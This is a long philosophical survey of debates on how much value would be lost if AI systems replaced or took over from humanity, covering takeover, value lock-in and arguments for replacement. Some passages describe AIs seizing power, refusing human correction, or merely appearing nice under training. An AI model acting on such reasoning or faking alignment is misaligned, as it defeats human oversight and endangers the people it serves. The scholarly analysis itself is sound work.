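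Soares traces human concern for strangers to particular conditions in our evolution. Our ancestors depended on people outside their own families and couldn't calculate exactly what each favour was worth to them. Natural selection then didn't have time to narrow their sympathies again. AI training instead rewards, roughly, success at tasks that developers choose because the tasks seem to require intelligence. Soares therefore expects AI goals to overlap with ours much less than the goals of evolved aliens would. He thinks the likely result is a universe full of some repeated microscopic pattern that nobody enjoys.

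This account of evolution is speculative, and Soares has only one species to generalise from. But the fact that AIs are trained on human text doesn't fully rebut his argument. A con artist can understand kindness well without being kind, and Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. He claims only that learning the concepts makes similar preferences more likely.

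Commercial pressure might help too. Barnett observes that developers want models that seem altruistic and kind, even inhumanly so, and he finds it implausible that such a model would be completely alien underneath. Shah objects that an inhumanly kind mind is already unlike ours, and that its kindness might not last.

In 2018, Christiano compared AIs with corporations, based on why people build them. Parents raise children for their own sake, whereas companies mostly want AI to do useful work. Christiano says it isn't obvious that we would avoid building something like a corporation for that purpose. But he calls the analogies with children and corporations both inaccurate, and considers the question of whether to welcome flourishing AIs too complicated to answer with either.

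Christiano also disagrees with Soares about how little an AI would care for us. Humans care slightly about the wishes of creatures too weak to bargain with them, and humans are the only example we have of minds at our level. He thinks this makes it unreasonable to be nearly certain that AIs would care nothing for people. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent.

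A trace of kindness, however, would matter a lot to the people now alive but barely raise r. If the AIs set aside one trillionth of Bostrom's supercluster for humans, that share would have room for 10^11 people, more than ten times the present population, but it would raise r by 10^-12. One reader asked Christiano why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano conceded that such an AI might care about humans in ways that conflicted with what they wanted.

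### What a takeover would reveal about the AI

An AI that seized power would not be a typical AI, and the seizure would be evidence about its values. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) examines this evidence by comparing a takeover by an AI with one by a person or small group using AI.

Davidson expects ordinary AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, so evolution favoured these traits. AI developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward, and they can monitor a system's behaviour and even its thinking much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He describes today's models as nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people.

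This is his impression, and he doesn't support it with measurements. Even careful tests of today's models would mainly show how they behave while people are in charge and reward good conduct, and nobody has yet observed an AI that no one could stop. As Davidson points out, training that rewards good conduct rewards a model for appearing nice, so a model that cares about people and a model that only pretends to could do equally well. We have the same difficulty with humans, because what people say they would do as dictator of the world may differ from what they would actually do with that power.

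Davidson also expects training to change. Developers are running out of internet text, and future systems may learn mostly from automated environments, such as games and software projects, that reward success. This could give them drives to make progress minute by minute or to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. AIs with such drives might use much of the future for purposes almost worthless from a human perspective. He still expects them to retain some concern for people and to create a lot of value.

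An AI's job could also matter. Davidson expects developers to train counselling and teaching AIs largely to be kind, and manufacturing and research AIs mostly to get results. He suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company where it would deal with colleagues and customers, with evaluators sometimes checking how it treated them.

Even if AIs have better values than humans on average, the AIs that seize power can have worse values than the humans who would. This can happen when AI values are much more spread out than human values. We know roughly how much human values vary, but AI values might be anything from excellent to utterly strange. Suppose we score values on a scale, and the scores follow bell curves. AIs average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, while humans average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If only those who score below 50 would seize power, the AIs that did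 so would average about 32 and the humans about 45.

Davidson then qualifies this argument. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts human correction and respects laws and property. An AI with excellent goals might take over to achieve them. If willingness to seize power had nothing to do with how good an AI's goals were, the AIs that took over would still average 70. Davidson expects something in between. He would treat a takeover as strong evidence that training for cooperation had failed and moderate evidence that training for good values had too. Unlike Soares, he doubts that AIs would care about anything very alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs will use.

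In another EA Forum discussion, two participants disagreed about how strong this evidence is. One defined a takeover as an AI coup or revolution, put its probability at perhaps 25 percent, and reasoned that developers whose AI overthrew them had probably failed to give it the values they wanted. The other replied that evolution and human upbringing also reward deception, and that "takeover" is vague enough to describe Europe's conquests in the age of imperialism. A slow transfer of work and property to AIs would be much weaker evidence about their values than a coup, so r may be higher if the replacement is gradual.

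People who seize power are unusual too. Davidson thinks they are more likely to be narcissistic or psychopathic, and that an AI would probably lack the human motives of sadism and revenge. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be competent enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes. Overall, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

That doesn't imply that r is close to 1, because human control need not mean dictatorship. Suppose that human control has an 80 percent chance of leading to a future worth 1, in which many people share power, and a 20 percent chance of leading to a dictatorship worth 0.2. The average human future is then worth 0.84. An AI takeover that led to a future worth 0.3 would be better than the dictatorship, but r would be 0.3/0.84, or about 0.36.

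### Guesses at the ratio

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if we feel able to judge an AI civilisation worse than a human one, we have no strong reason to refuse similar judgements, such as whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future. Several people have given judgements about AI, some of them numerical, but none based on measurement.

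| Who | Judgement | Implied value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Compared with a future he would endorse on reflection, humans would achieve between a fifth and a twentieth of the value, and unaligned AIs between a twentieth and a hundredth | 0.25 if both higher figures are right, 0.2 if both lower ones are |
| The forum participant who sees a coup as evidence of bad values | AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and aliens 50–90% | 0.1 to 0.3 |
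| The participant who disagreed | Unaligned AIs built tomorrow would achieve 15% of the value of aligned AIs built tomorrow | 0.15 |
| Soares | Misaligned AI would by default produce a wasteland | Close to 0 |
| Barnett | Alignment work has more than a 30% chance, maybe more than 40%, of doing harm by total utilitarian standards | Above or below 1 |

The estimates clustered around 0.2 are weaker evidence than they appear, because the people who gave them belong to a small community and know one another's arguments. The participant who gave 10–30 percent had spent about one day on the question, and guessed that everyone whose judgement might be worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. The 15 percent figure comes from someone who cares especially about the people and communities that exist now, and who valued aligned AIs at only 50 percent if they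 arrived a century later, so it isn't an estimate of welfare.

The first participant would trust aliens more than AIs because aliens are in roughly the same position as us. This participant would also be fairly happy to hand the universe to dogs that people had carefully made as intelligent as humans. The other participant found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, since AIs learn from our data and aliens don't.

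Soares shares the preference for aliens. His rough odds for a world in which humanity never builds superintelligence include an 80 percent chance that aliens or their AIs eventually overpower us, but they still imply about a 39 percent chance of an outcome he calls "pretty good" or better. He expects far worse from misaligned AI, partly because he thinks almost none of it would be conscious.

Barnett's position may be less favourable to the fixed-size argument than it appears. He told Shah that a 60 percent chance of AIs being less utilitarian than humans would be consistent with his post. If the AI future is worth half as much as the human one in those cases (r = 0.5) and 1.5 times as much in the other 40 percent, the expected value of r is 0.9. If the human future holds 10^23 lives, the expected loss is then equivalent to 10^22 lives. For the expected value of r to be 1, r would have to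 be 1.75 in the favourable cases.

These judgements also use different standards. Barnett asks about total utilitarian welfare, whereas Greenblatt asks what he would value after long reflection. A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AIs might seem empty of what we care about, even if the AIs reflected deeply on morality and did nothing we would find offensive. The comment contrasts this with the "worthy successor" view, whose supporters think a great future must differ radically from humanity today. Supporters of the two views could agree on every fact about an AI civilisation and still assign r values at opposite ends of the scale.

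### How good the human future would be

The ratio depends on the human future as much as on the AI one. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that under human control, the future would probably lose most of its possible value, even if everyone became wealthy and free. People might own digital minds as they now own software, or let whoever arrived first claim each part of space. They might fill the galaxy with blissful minds even if friendship and knowledge also matter, or with rich, striving lives even if only pleasure matters. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with grave wrongs, such as slavery, and these wrongs often weren't obvious at the time.

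As a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 0.03

A future better than 99.9 percent of the others is worth about 0.48, and the average future is worth only 6 or 7 percent of that. One bad score is enough to ruin a future that does well on everything else.

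Because this model multiplies the factors, modest differences between humans and AIs can have a large combined effect. If AIs did four-fifths as well as humans on each of the five factors, r would be 0.8^5, or about 0.33. But a serious human failure on one factor could raise r above 1. Suppose humans scored 0.1 for their treatment of digital minds and AIs scored 0.8. Even if AIs did half as well as humans on two other factors and equally well on the rest, r would be 8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.

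Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1 percent of its possible value. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent. A low figure for humans brings r close to 1 only if AIs would do about as well. If humans achieved 10 percent of the best feasible value and AIs 2 percent, r would be 0.2, and replacement would lose 8 percent of the best feasible value. If humans could have achieved all of it, the same r would mean a loss of 80 percent.

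MacAskill's figure is low partly because he doubts the moral convergence that Greenblatt expects. Forethought's essay gives the analogy of two people who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. People now agree that health and wealth are important largely because these help with almost any aim. With enough technology, someone who valued only pleasure and someone who valued only satisfied desires would design very different lives.

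Strong convergence wouldn't clearly favour humans. If careful reflection led almost any intelligent mind to the same conclusions and made it want to act on them, AIs would get there too, and r would be close to 1. Greenblatt's argument depends on a weaker convergence, in which reflection leads many humans to similar conclusions but many AIs to different ones.

According to Forethought's essay, the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial agreement combined with trade. Some people would aim at what is good overall and bargain with everyone else. Those who mainly wanted a comfortable life near home might give up distant galaxies for little in return, so the first group could end up with far more than a thousandth of the stars even if it began with only a thousandth of the resources, as in Shah's model. After a violent AI takeover, humans would have little or nothing to trade, and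 the creation of good lives would depend on whether any of the AIs wanted them.

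## Value drift, lock-in and other civilisations

A critic who puts the value ratio r at 0.2 compares the AI future with a human future that stays worth having for as long as it lasts, but human values might change beyond recognition. When Barnett contrasts AI with an asteroid, he compares the AI future with a universe that stays empty, though another civilisation might settle it if we don't.

### Replacement by the next generation

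Unless somebody halts ageing, everyone now alive will die and leave the world to other people. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett therefore describes our choice as between two ways of being replaced. We can die of old age over the coming decades and leave the world to the next generation of humans, or we can build advanced AI, perhaps live much longer, and risk leaving the world to machines. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he is happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would give it to human children who don't share his exact values.

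In 2025 Barnett invented the word "shumanity" for the people alive today, as opposed to "humanity", which includes everyone who could ever live. In the normal course of events, shumanity and its particular values will be gone within about a century. Barnett counts this as a major loss, and he doubts that replacement by AI would obviously be much worse.

Rohin Shah replied to an earlier version of this argument that his values correlate more closely with those of future humans than with an unaligned AI's, because he shares far more background with the humans. His reply could hold even if values aren't genetic, since some values may help almost any human culture function but be of no use to a society of AIs. A commenter on Barnett's 2025 post agreed that it would be terrible if the next generation suddenly stopped caring about almost everything the present one cares about, but thought this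 very unlikely with children and quite likely with AI.

Barnett fairly points out that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force five hundred or a thousand years ago, so ordinary human generations may not preserve it very well either. This shows that human values change a great deal, but not that AI values would end up the same.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human values have changed mostly through competition, accident and economic growth, and little through careful thought. He expects them to keep changing this way with or without AI. Some people object that AI would change values faster. Hanson replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that cultural change without AI should be pretty fast too, and that he isn't sure why speed in calendar time should matter more than speed relative to the events people live through.

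The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what would follow if Hanson's view were true and our distant descendants wanted nothing that we would value, even after long reflection. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try to influence human values as well as AI values, but not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

This sounds arrogant, since we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match their own. But Carlsmith points out that almost anybody is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves would have approved on reflection. If someone had explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might have agreed, and then its abolition was no loss by his own standards. Carlsmith still feels some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to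 control what later people want.

Drift therefore lowers the value of the human future only when the new values are worse. Suppose the AI future would be worth a fifth of a human future that kept good values, and that human control has an even chance of drifting into something just as poor. The average human future is then worth 0.6, so r is about 0.33 (0.2/0.6). Replacement loses 0.4 of the undrifted future's value instead of 0.8, which is still an astronomical loss. The loss would shrink to the eight billion deaths only if nearly every human future drifted until it was as poor as the AI future.

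One participant in another online discussion seems to expect similar drift. This person argued that if solving alignment only delays an astronomical loss, then solving it isn't astronomically important. That is correct, but drift on this scale would damage Bostrom's argument too, because an asteroid would destroy only a future that was about to lose its value anyway.

### If the two futures converge

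Human and AI civilisations might also end up equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. It compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent.

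If this is right, an AI civilisation that began with some real concern for welfare might eventually do as well as ours, while one that began with none would stay worthless. The ratio r would usually be close to 1 or 0, and an intermediate estimate such as 0.2 would only reflect our uncertainty about which.

There is an economic argument for expecting such a pull. Suppose that a person's preferences have the form

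U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what the person spends on selfish wants and y is what the person spends on moral aims. The function f flattens out as selfish wants run short, but g keeps rising at a steady rate. Somebody who owns a galaxy has long since bought every comfort, so even a faint wish to do good will direct nearly all of the remaining wealth.

MacAskill and Assadi find several gaps in this argument. Some selfish wants may never have diminishing returns, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand has no limit. People may also have mistaken moral aims, and use their galaxies to build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments that would change his mind. An AI that ruled alone could presumably do the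 same.

Competition could make civilisations alike without any moral insight. A commenter in a forum discussion of value drift argued that during the Neolithic Revolution, the shift to farming, values changed to a significant degree because technology and the economy had changed. In their view, the shift wasn't caused by people becoming less egalitarian or more tolerant of slavery and disease. If similar pressures shape a civilisation spread across the stars, it may matter little who founded it. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the pressures are strong enough to make one kind of society inevitable, because later people should understand them and be able to coordinate against them.

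A good deal depends on when the two futures converge. Suppose that for 10,000 years the AI civilisation produces a fifth as much value as the human one would have, and that for the rest of a billion years they are equally good. The shortfall is

0.8 × 10,000 years = 8,000 years' worth of value

which makes r for the whole future 0.999992. Lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point is then worth 80 years of delay. If the gap never closed, it would be worth eight million.

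In a fully settled supercluster, even those 8,000 years amount to 8 × 10^24 lives, by Bostrom's cautious estimate of the population. If the two civilisations converged before the settlers had gone far, the difference between them would affect only a small population. Convergence can therefore bring us close to the fixed-size argument only if it happens early and is nearly complete.

### Lock-in

Values might instead stop changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that "lock-in" occurs when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or starts being drawn towards such a state. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

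One way lock-in could happen is that advanced AI enforces a constitution or a set of laws forever. Human institutions decay partly because the people who run them die and their successors interpret the rules differently. Digital agents could avoid this by copying themselves exactly, storing backups in many places, and reloading an old version to check that their goals haven't changed. A government with no rivals could use such agents to keep the same system in place for as long as it had energy.

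The other way values could be locked in is through the division of space. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it even against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit specific targets from light years away, and the defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is this easy, whoever first settles a region could keep it indefinitely, and their values would persist there.

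Much earlier events could then have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator with a secure hold on power for only ten years. In that time he finds a way to rule for another twenty, during which advanced AI arrives and makes his rule permanent.

An AI takeover would give the AIs these tools from the start. They might still want the same things a billion years later as in their first century. The gap between their civilisation and ours would then never close, and the loss would be the full (1 − r)H, where H is the value of the human future. Easy defence would make it harder for surviving humans to win back territory, though it would also protect any share of space they had secured beforehand.

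In the online discussion about delayed losses, someone objected to the prediction that values would drift, saying that drift could hardly continue "against the will of one or more nearby gpu clusters", meaning the AIs that would hold the real power. In a similar exchange, somebody asked why solving alignment for one generation of AIs should fix the values of every later generation. That doubt seems reasonable where many AIs compete, though less so under a single ruler, because each competing AI can check its own copies for changes but can't stop a rival with different goals from growing faster.

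Humans could use the same technology to lock in their own mistakes, such as denying legal protection to digital minds. Lock-in prolongs the difference between human and AI control, whichever is better.

The opposing view, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "persistence skepticism", is that almost all events, including world wars, global dictatorships and radical cultural changes, have effects that eventually fade. Only the extinction of the civilisation that humans began has permanent effects. This is probably the most favourable view for the fixed-size argument. An asteroid would still be an astronomical loss because it would end that civilisation, whereas AI successors would continue it, and any difference they made at the start would disappear.

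Barnett's doubt that anyone today can predictably shape the far future is different, because it concerns the effects of our own actions rather than those of a takeover. Safety research done today might make no predictable difference to who ends up in control, even if that control would last forever. In that case, replacement would be an astronomical loss that we didn't know how to prevent.

No regime has ever made itself permanent, which supports the sceptics of lock-in. But no past ruler could make exact copies of loyal officials or check them against a backup. The argument for lock-in depends on technology that nobody has yet used to run a state, so it would be rash to be sure of either view. Suppose the difference between human and AI control has only a 10 percent chance of being permanent, and otherwise disappears at once. If r is 0.2 in the permanent case, the expected shortfall is 8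 percent of H. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 800,000 years if the future lasts a billion years.

### Intelligence evolving again on Earth

The other side of Barnett's contrast is the asteroid. If it killed every human but left other animals alive, a new intelligent species might evolve. One estimate on the EA Forum starts from 66 million years, roughly the time since the dinosaurs died out, and doubles it to allow for further catastrophes along the way. It treats the wait as random, with an average of 132 million years, and assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion. The probability that no such species evolves in time is then

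e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005

or about one in two thousand.

Another forum calculation starts from the roughly 5.5 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The same formula then gives a probability of about 10^-79 that nothing like us would evolve again. The writer adds that the true figure is higher because the model could be wrong, and it is surely much higher. The calculation assumes that apes survive whatever kills us, and it infers a rate from a single case. That case isn't a random sample, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

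Suppose, though, that the wait is 132 million years and the new species does as well as we would have done. In a future that would otherwise have lasted a billion years, the delay removes about 13 percent of the value. For a total utilitarian, an asteroid would then be less bad than replacement by any AI civilisation with r below 0.87. The new species would also have to survive its own nuclear weapons and AI, so the real loss from the asteroid would be larger.

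An AI civilisation would be unlikely to leave the Earth undisturbed long enough for another intelligent species to evolve. One commenter guessed, with little confidence, that at least 90 percent of the ways humans could go extinct involve intelligent AI or something else that would seriously limit a second chance. Another observed that if intelligence evolves easily, it is probably also easier to build. Evidence that intelligence would return quickly should therefore make us worry less about most other causes of extinction and more about AI.

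### Aliens in the same space

As Bostrom conceded when he limited his estimates to the Virgo Supercluster, aliens might settle parts of a larger region before we could get there. They might therefore use the stars we failed to reach.

Greaves argues that the extinction of life from Earth should count as an existential catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation exists elsewhere in the universe. This seems right as a definition, but the size of the loss still depends on whether the aliens would use what we left behind.

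In a series of posts on space-faring civilisations, Maxime Riché tries to estimate what fraction of the resources claimed by a civilisation from Earth would go to other civilisations if ours never existed. His best guess is 84 percent, based on simulations by Tristan Cook (2022), and his conservative figure is 64 percent, from a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden. In Finnveden's model, humanity gets about 5 percent of the universe within its reach, and 36 percent of that share would go unclaimed if we weren't there to take it.

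These percentages depend on a choice between two theories of rational decision, so they are not ordinary probabilities that aliens exist. According to causal decision theory, we should consider only what our actions cause. Our actions then matter most in worlds where we are alone, because our descendants could take the most there, and Riché finds that little of our share would go to anyone else.

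According to evidential decision theory, we should also consider what our choices indicate about the choices of others, including exact copies of ourselves in distant parts of a very large universe. There should be more such copies where civilisations are more common, so worlds with many civilisations get more weight in our decisions. The effect weakens once there is about one civilisation per reachable region, because in a very crowded universe we would probably have seen another civilisation by now. Both of Riché's figures assume a cautious version of evidential decision theory that includes only exact copies, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the figures.

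Riché also lists considerations that the models leave out. The Earth might produce another civilisation during the one to two billion years it stays habitable, which would raise the share that others recover. Resources that decay before latecomers arrive would lower it.

Even if the share is right, it measures resources, not welfare. Riché suspects that different civilisations would get similar value from the same resources, since we have no particular reason to think ours is exceptional, but he treats this as a separate hypothesis that still needs testing. One critic replied that we can influence which of many directions the human future takes, but can do nothing about the aliens. This is a good reason to try to improve the human future, but it doesn't show which future would be better.

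Let s be the share of our resources that aliens would take after an asteroid, and a the value they would get from those resources compared with humans. The asteroid then leaves saH, while replacement leaves rH, so replacement is the greater loss whenever

r < s × a

If s is 0.84 and a is 0.7, the middle of one forum participant's guess about aliens, the asteroid leaves 0.59H and an AI future with r at 0.2 leaves 0.2H. Replacement therefore loses 0.8H and the asteroid loses 0.41H. This reverses Barnett's contrast, because the AI that carries on a civilisation does about twice as much damage as the asteroid that leaves none. If we are nearly alone and s is only 0.1, the asteroid leaves 0.07H and is again the worse of the two.

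A reader of an essay by Paul Christiano on this subject concluded that if valuable alien life could probably exist in the part of the universe that our descendants could affect, an expanding AI with no moral value would be "much worse than blowing ourselves up with nukes". Nuclear war would leave the stars available to aliens, whereas the AI would take them first and, if star systems are easy to defend, keep them. The AI might also spread farther than humans would have, into regions that we would have left to aliens, in which case the loss would exceed H. Riché infers that preventing extinction deserves a lower priority than longtermists usually give it, and alignment a higher one.

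## Reasons to oppose replacement that do not count future lives

If r is 1, a total utilitarian sees no loss beyond the eight billion deaths, but many people would feel that something else had been lost too. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference seems to be that other people will survive them. This might matter because the survivors could have an enormous number of descendants, but at r = 1 the AIs make up for the loss of those descendants. It might also matter because humanity itself is worth preserving.

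### Dying out and being gone

Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everybody agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early. In 2025 Torres sorted the main positions by what they imply about the state that follows, and applied them to superintelligence:

- On equivalence views, the state adds nothing, so an extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it.
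- On further-loss views, the state is bad as well, because it rules out future happiness, art, science or moral progress.
- On pro-extinctionist views, the state is better than our continued existence, for instance because human suffering stops. Most people who hold such a view still oppose killing anyone to reach it.

Nearly all supporters of these views would call it terrible if a superintelligence slaughtered everyone with drones or engineered diseases. Torres, who broadly holds an equivalence view, thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. The views differ if the superintelligence instead persuades everyone, with good arguments and no pressure, to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this, a further-loss theorist sees a colossal tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist is pleased.

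An article in Salon distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species ends forever, from final extinction, in which it ends and leaves no successors. Replacement by thriving AIs would be terminal but not final. If r is 1, someone who regrets only the lost happiness has no further complaint, but someone who values humanity for its own sake still has one. A pessimist who wants humanity to end because conscious life contains too much suffering has no reason to welcome successors who suffer as much as we do.

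### The people alive today

Killing eight billion people would wrong every one of them, and nothing the AIs built later could compensate them. This is the fixed loss that Barnett accepts.

A fixed loss can still be far larger than it feels. Torres points out that the fourth death in a murder spree strikes us more than the 1,984,724th death in a war, though each is one death. People who knew that everyone was dying might also suffer in ways that victims of other disasters don't, because they couldn't console one another with the thought that the world wasn't ending.

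A count of lost years may also understate the wrong because it gives a killing and a fatal illness the same weight, while many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save. On that view, a developer who knowingly runs a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, without asking them, may act worse than a government that delays a cure, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

But Barnett's comparison with ageing implies that anyone who cares about the living as individuals should also care about treatments that advanced AI might bring them sooner. Concern for the living is therefore a reason both for and against delaying AI, and the balance depends on how large the risk is.

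### Humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Frick has in mind our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our responsiveness to moral reasons, our art and music, and our sense of history.

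This kind of value doesn't grow with the population. As the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns explains in *‘Humanity’*, we can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting more Sphinxes. She adds that humanity is more like a forest, because its members die. To keep a forest, people have to plant new trees in it, but they needn't plant other forests. Frick's reason therefore requires some future people who live well, but not 10^23 of them.

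An obvious reply to Frick is that AIs could have all the capacities on his list. If those capacities make humanity valuable, they would make AI successors valuable in the same way. Finneron-Burns answers with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots write the music, but it matters to us. She concludes that humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can, and that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. The second conclusion seems too strong, since it implies that a galaxy of flourishing minds is no better than an empty one. Someone can regard the end of humanity as a great loss and still be glad that something good came after it.

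Another reason to oppose replacement is that we often value a particular thing and not just its qualities. If a museum burns a Rembrandt and hangs an equally beautiful new painting in its place, visitors have still lost something. Mogensen describes a family of views on which we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. This objection still applies if r is 1, because that means only that the new civilisation is as good as the old one.

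Samuel Scheffler bases the importance of humanity's survival on people's attachments. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of his book of that name, explains that by "afterlife" he means the collective life of humanity after our own deaths. He argues that this collective life matters to us more than we ordinarily notice, and that our personal survival matters less than we suppose. In his view, valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and if humanity disappeared, so would its songs, friendships, family celebrations and jokes.

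But people might have successors who aren't human. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a good answer to Scheffler if people raise the machines to carry on what they care about, but a weak one if the machines kill everyone and keep our songs only as data. Both civilisations could contain the same welfare, so r could be the same for both. Scheffler's argument depends instead on how much of our way of life the successors would continue.

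The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was moved less by what extinction would destroy than by what it would leave unfinished. He saw human history as an exciting story with long-term endeavours still incomplete. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops this thought by distinguishing the value of continuing an activity from the value of making progress towards a goal. People can go on making art forever, and art has no obvious point of completion. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation takes it further. Knutzen thinks such progress would be meaningful even if it left future people no happier.

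An AI civilisation could presumably complete physics too, perhaps sooner than we would. If all that matters is that somebody understands nature, AIs that replaced us could do this work well. The relay race analogy suggests that more matters, because a stranger who knocks down the last runner and carries the baton over the line hasn't won the race for the team. Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but also says that we can care about such achievements whether or not we contribute to them. The argument is therefore clearly a reason to oppose extinction by asteroid, but less clearly a reason to oppose replacement by AIs that continue our science.

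### Replacement that people choose

Some philosophers would welcome a replacement if people chose it. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should let humanity die out once we can design artificial creatures that would live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. He assumes such creatures could be conscious, fall in love and write novels, and that their designers could leave out human vices such as cruelty.

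Shiller starts from the duty, which most people accept, not to greatly harm future generations for a comparatively small gain to ourselves, even when our choice affects which people come to exist. He finds no convincing way to separate this from a duty to greatly benefit future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves. He concludes that if making future generations artificial would give them much better lives, we have a strong moral reason to do it.

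Shiller doesn't defend an AI takeover. He rules out imposing replacement on people against their wishes, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having children. Nobody would have to die early, because each human generation could be smaller than the last. His argument also depends on the successors' lives being much better than ours, so it gives no reason for replacement when r is 1. An AI that killed everyone and then had lives only as good as ours would meet none of these conditions.

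He considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that designers could make artificial minds far more varied than human ones, and that a few small human communities could remain. The second point also limits Frick's argument, because a protected population of a few million might be enough to preserve humanity in a flourishing state while AIs held the rest of the supercluster. The final value of humanity would then be a reason to prevent extinction, but a much weaker reason to insist on human control.

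Shiller also looks for something valuable in us that machines couldn't reproduce. He suggests naturalness, but thinks it would be ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. A shared history seems a better candidate. A machine given false memories of a grandmother still wouldn't be her grandchild. People can care about that connection without claiming that it makes human lives happier.

### Whether this is speciesism

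Barnett doesn't object to caring more about some people than others. He is partial to his family, his friends and many other people now alive, and takes a more impartial, utilitarian view of people who don't yet exist. But he finds attachment to the human species as an abstract category confusing. He compares it to an ideological nationalist's wish for the nation to survive whatever happens to the people in it. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to check whether they favour an arbitrary group.

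Some commenters on Barnett's 2025 post replied that any judgement that one future is worse than another has to start from somebody's values, and that people arguing with other people can only appeal to human values. Barnett asked whose values they meant, since an individual, the present generation and humanity across all time may want very different things.

Another objection was that Barnett also chooses what matters, only a little more broadly, since he includes beings with sentience or preferences but leaves out rocks and plants. Barnett, who doesn't believe in objective moral truths, accepted that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, but defended it as a standard theory and the one effective altruists use most often.

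This concession limits the charge of speciesism to people who profess strict impartiality and also want the human species to survive for its own sake. Those people are inconsistent, but the charge doesn't show that people who never professed impartiality have made a mistake. The commenters' replies also prove less than they might seem to, because a racist could say that every judgement starts from someone's values. Shiller warns that attachment to our own kind has led to familiar biases about sex and race, and says we should try to set such biases aside.

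The difference between an attachment and a prejudice may lie in how a person treats outsiders. A mother can love her own child most without thinking that another child's pain counts for less. Similarly, someone could give the welfare of AIs its full weight and still believe that human extinction is a loss that the AIs' happiness doesn't cancel. Dismissing an AI's suffering merely because the AI is not human would be speciesism in the objectionable sense.

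### A century of utopia or two years of misery

Barnett tests how much people care about the species by imagining two scenarios. In scenario A, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In scenario B, everyone gets two more hellish years, then dies in pain, and a completely different set of biological humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would far prefer A, even though humanity goes extinct. He doesn't think the case applies directly to AI, but he takes it to suggest that avoiding extinction isn't the main thing people care about.

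He is probably right about the preference, although he reports no survey. That preference would show that most people don't put the survival of the species above everything else. They could still give it some weight, because A is better in every other respect that affects the living. In A, they get fifty times as many years, live them happily, and die painlessly. To isolate the value of the species, we would have to offer the same century of utopia in both scenarios and vary only who comes next.

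We could then shorten the utopia in the scenario that preserves humanity until people became indifferent. Someone who preferred 99 years followed by new humans to 100 years followed by aliens would give up a year of happy life for each of eight billion people. They would therefore value the survival of the species at eight billion years of happy life or more, the equivalent of at least 80 million lives of a century each. Someone who would give up only a day per person would value it at about 22 million years.

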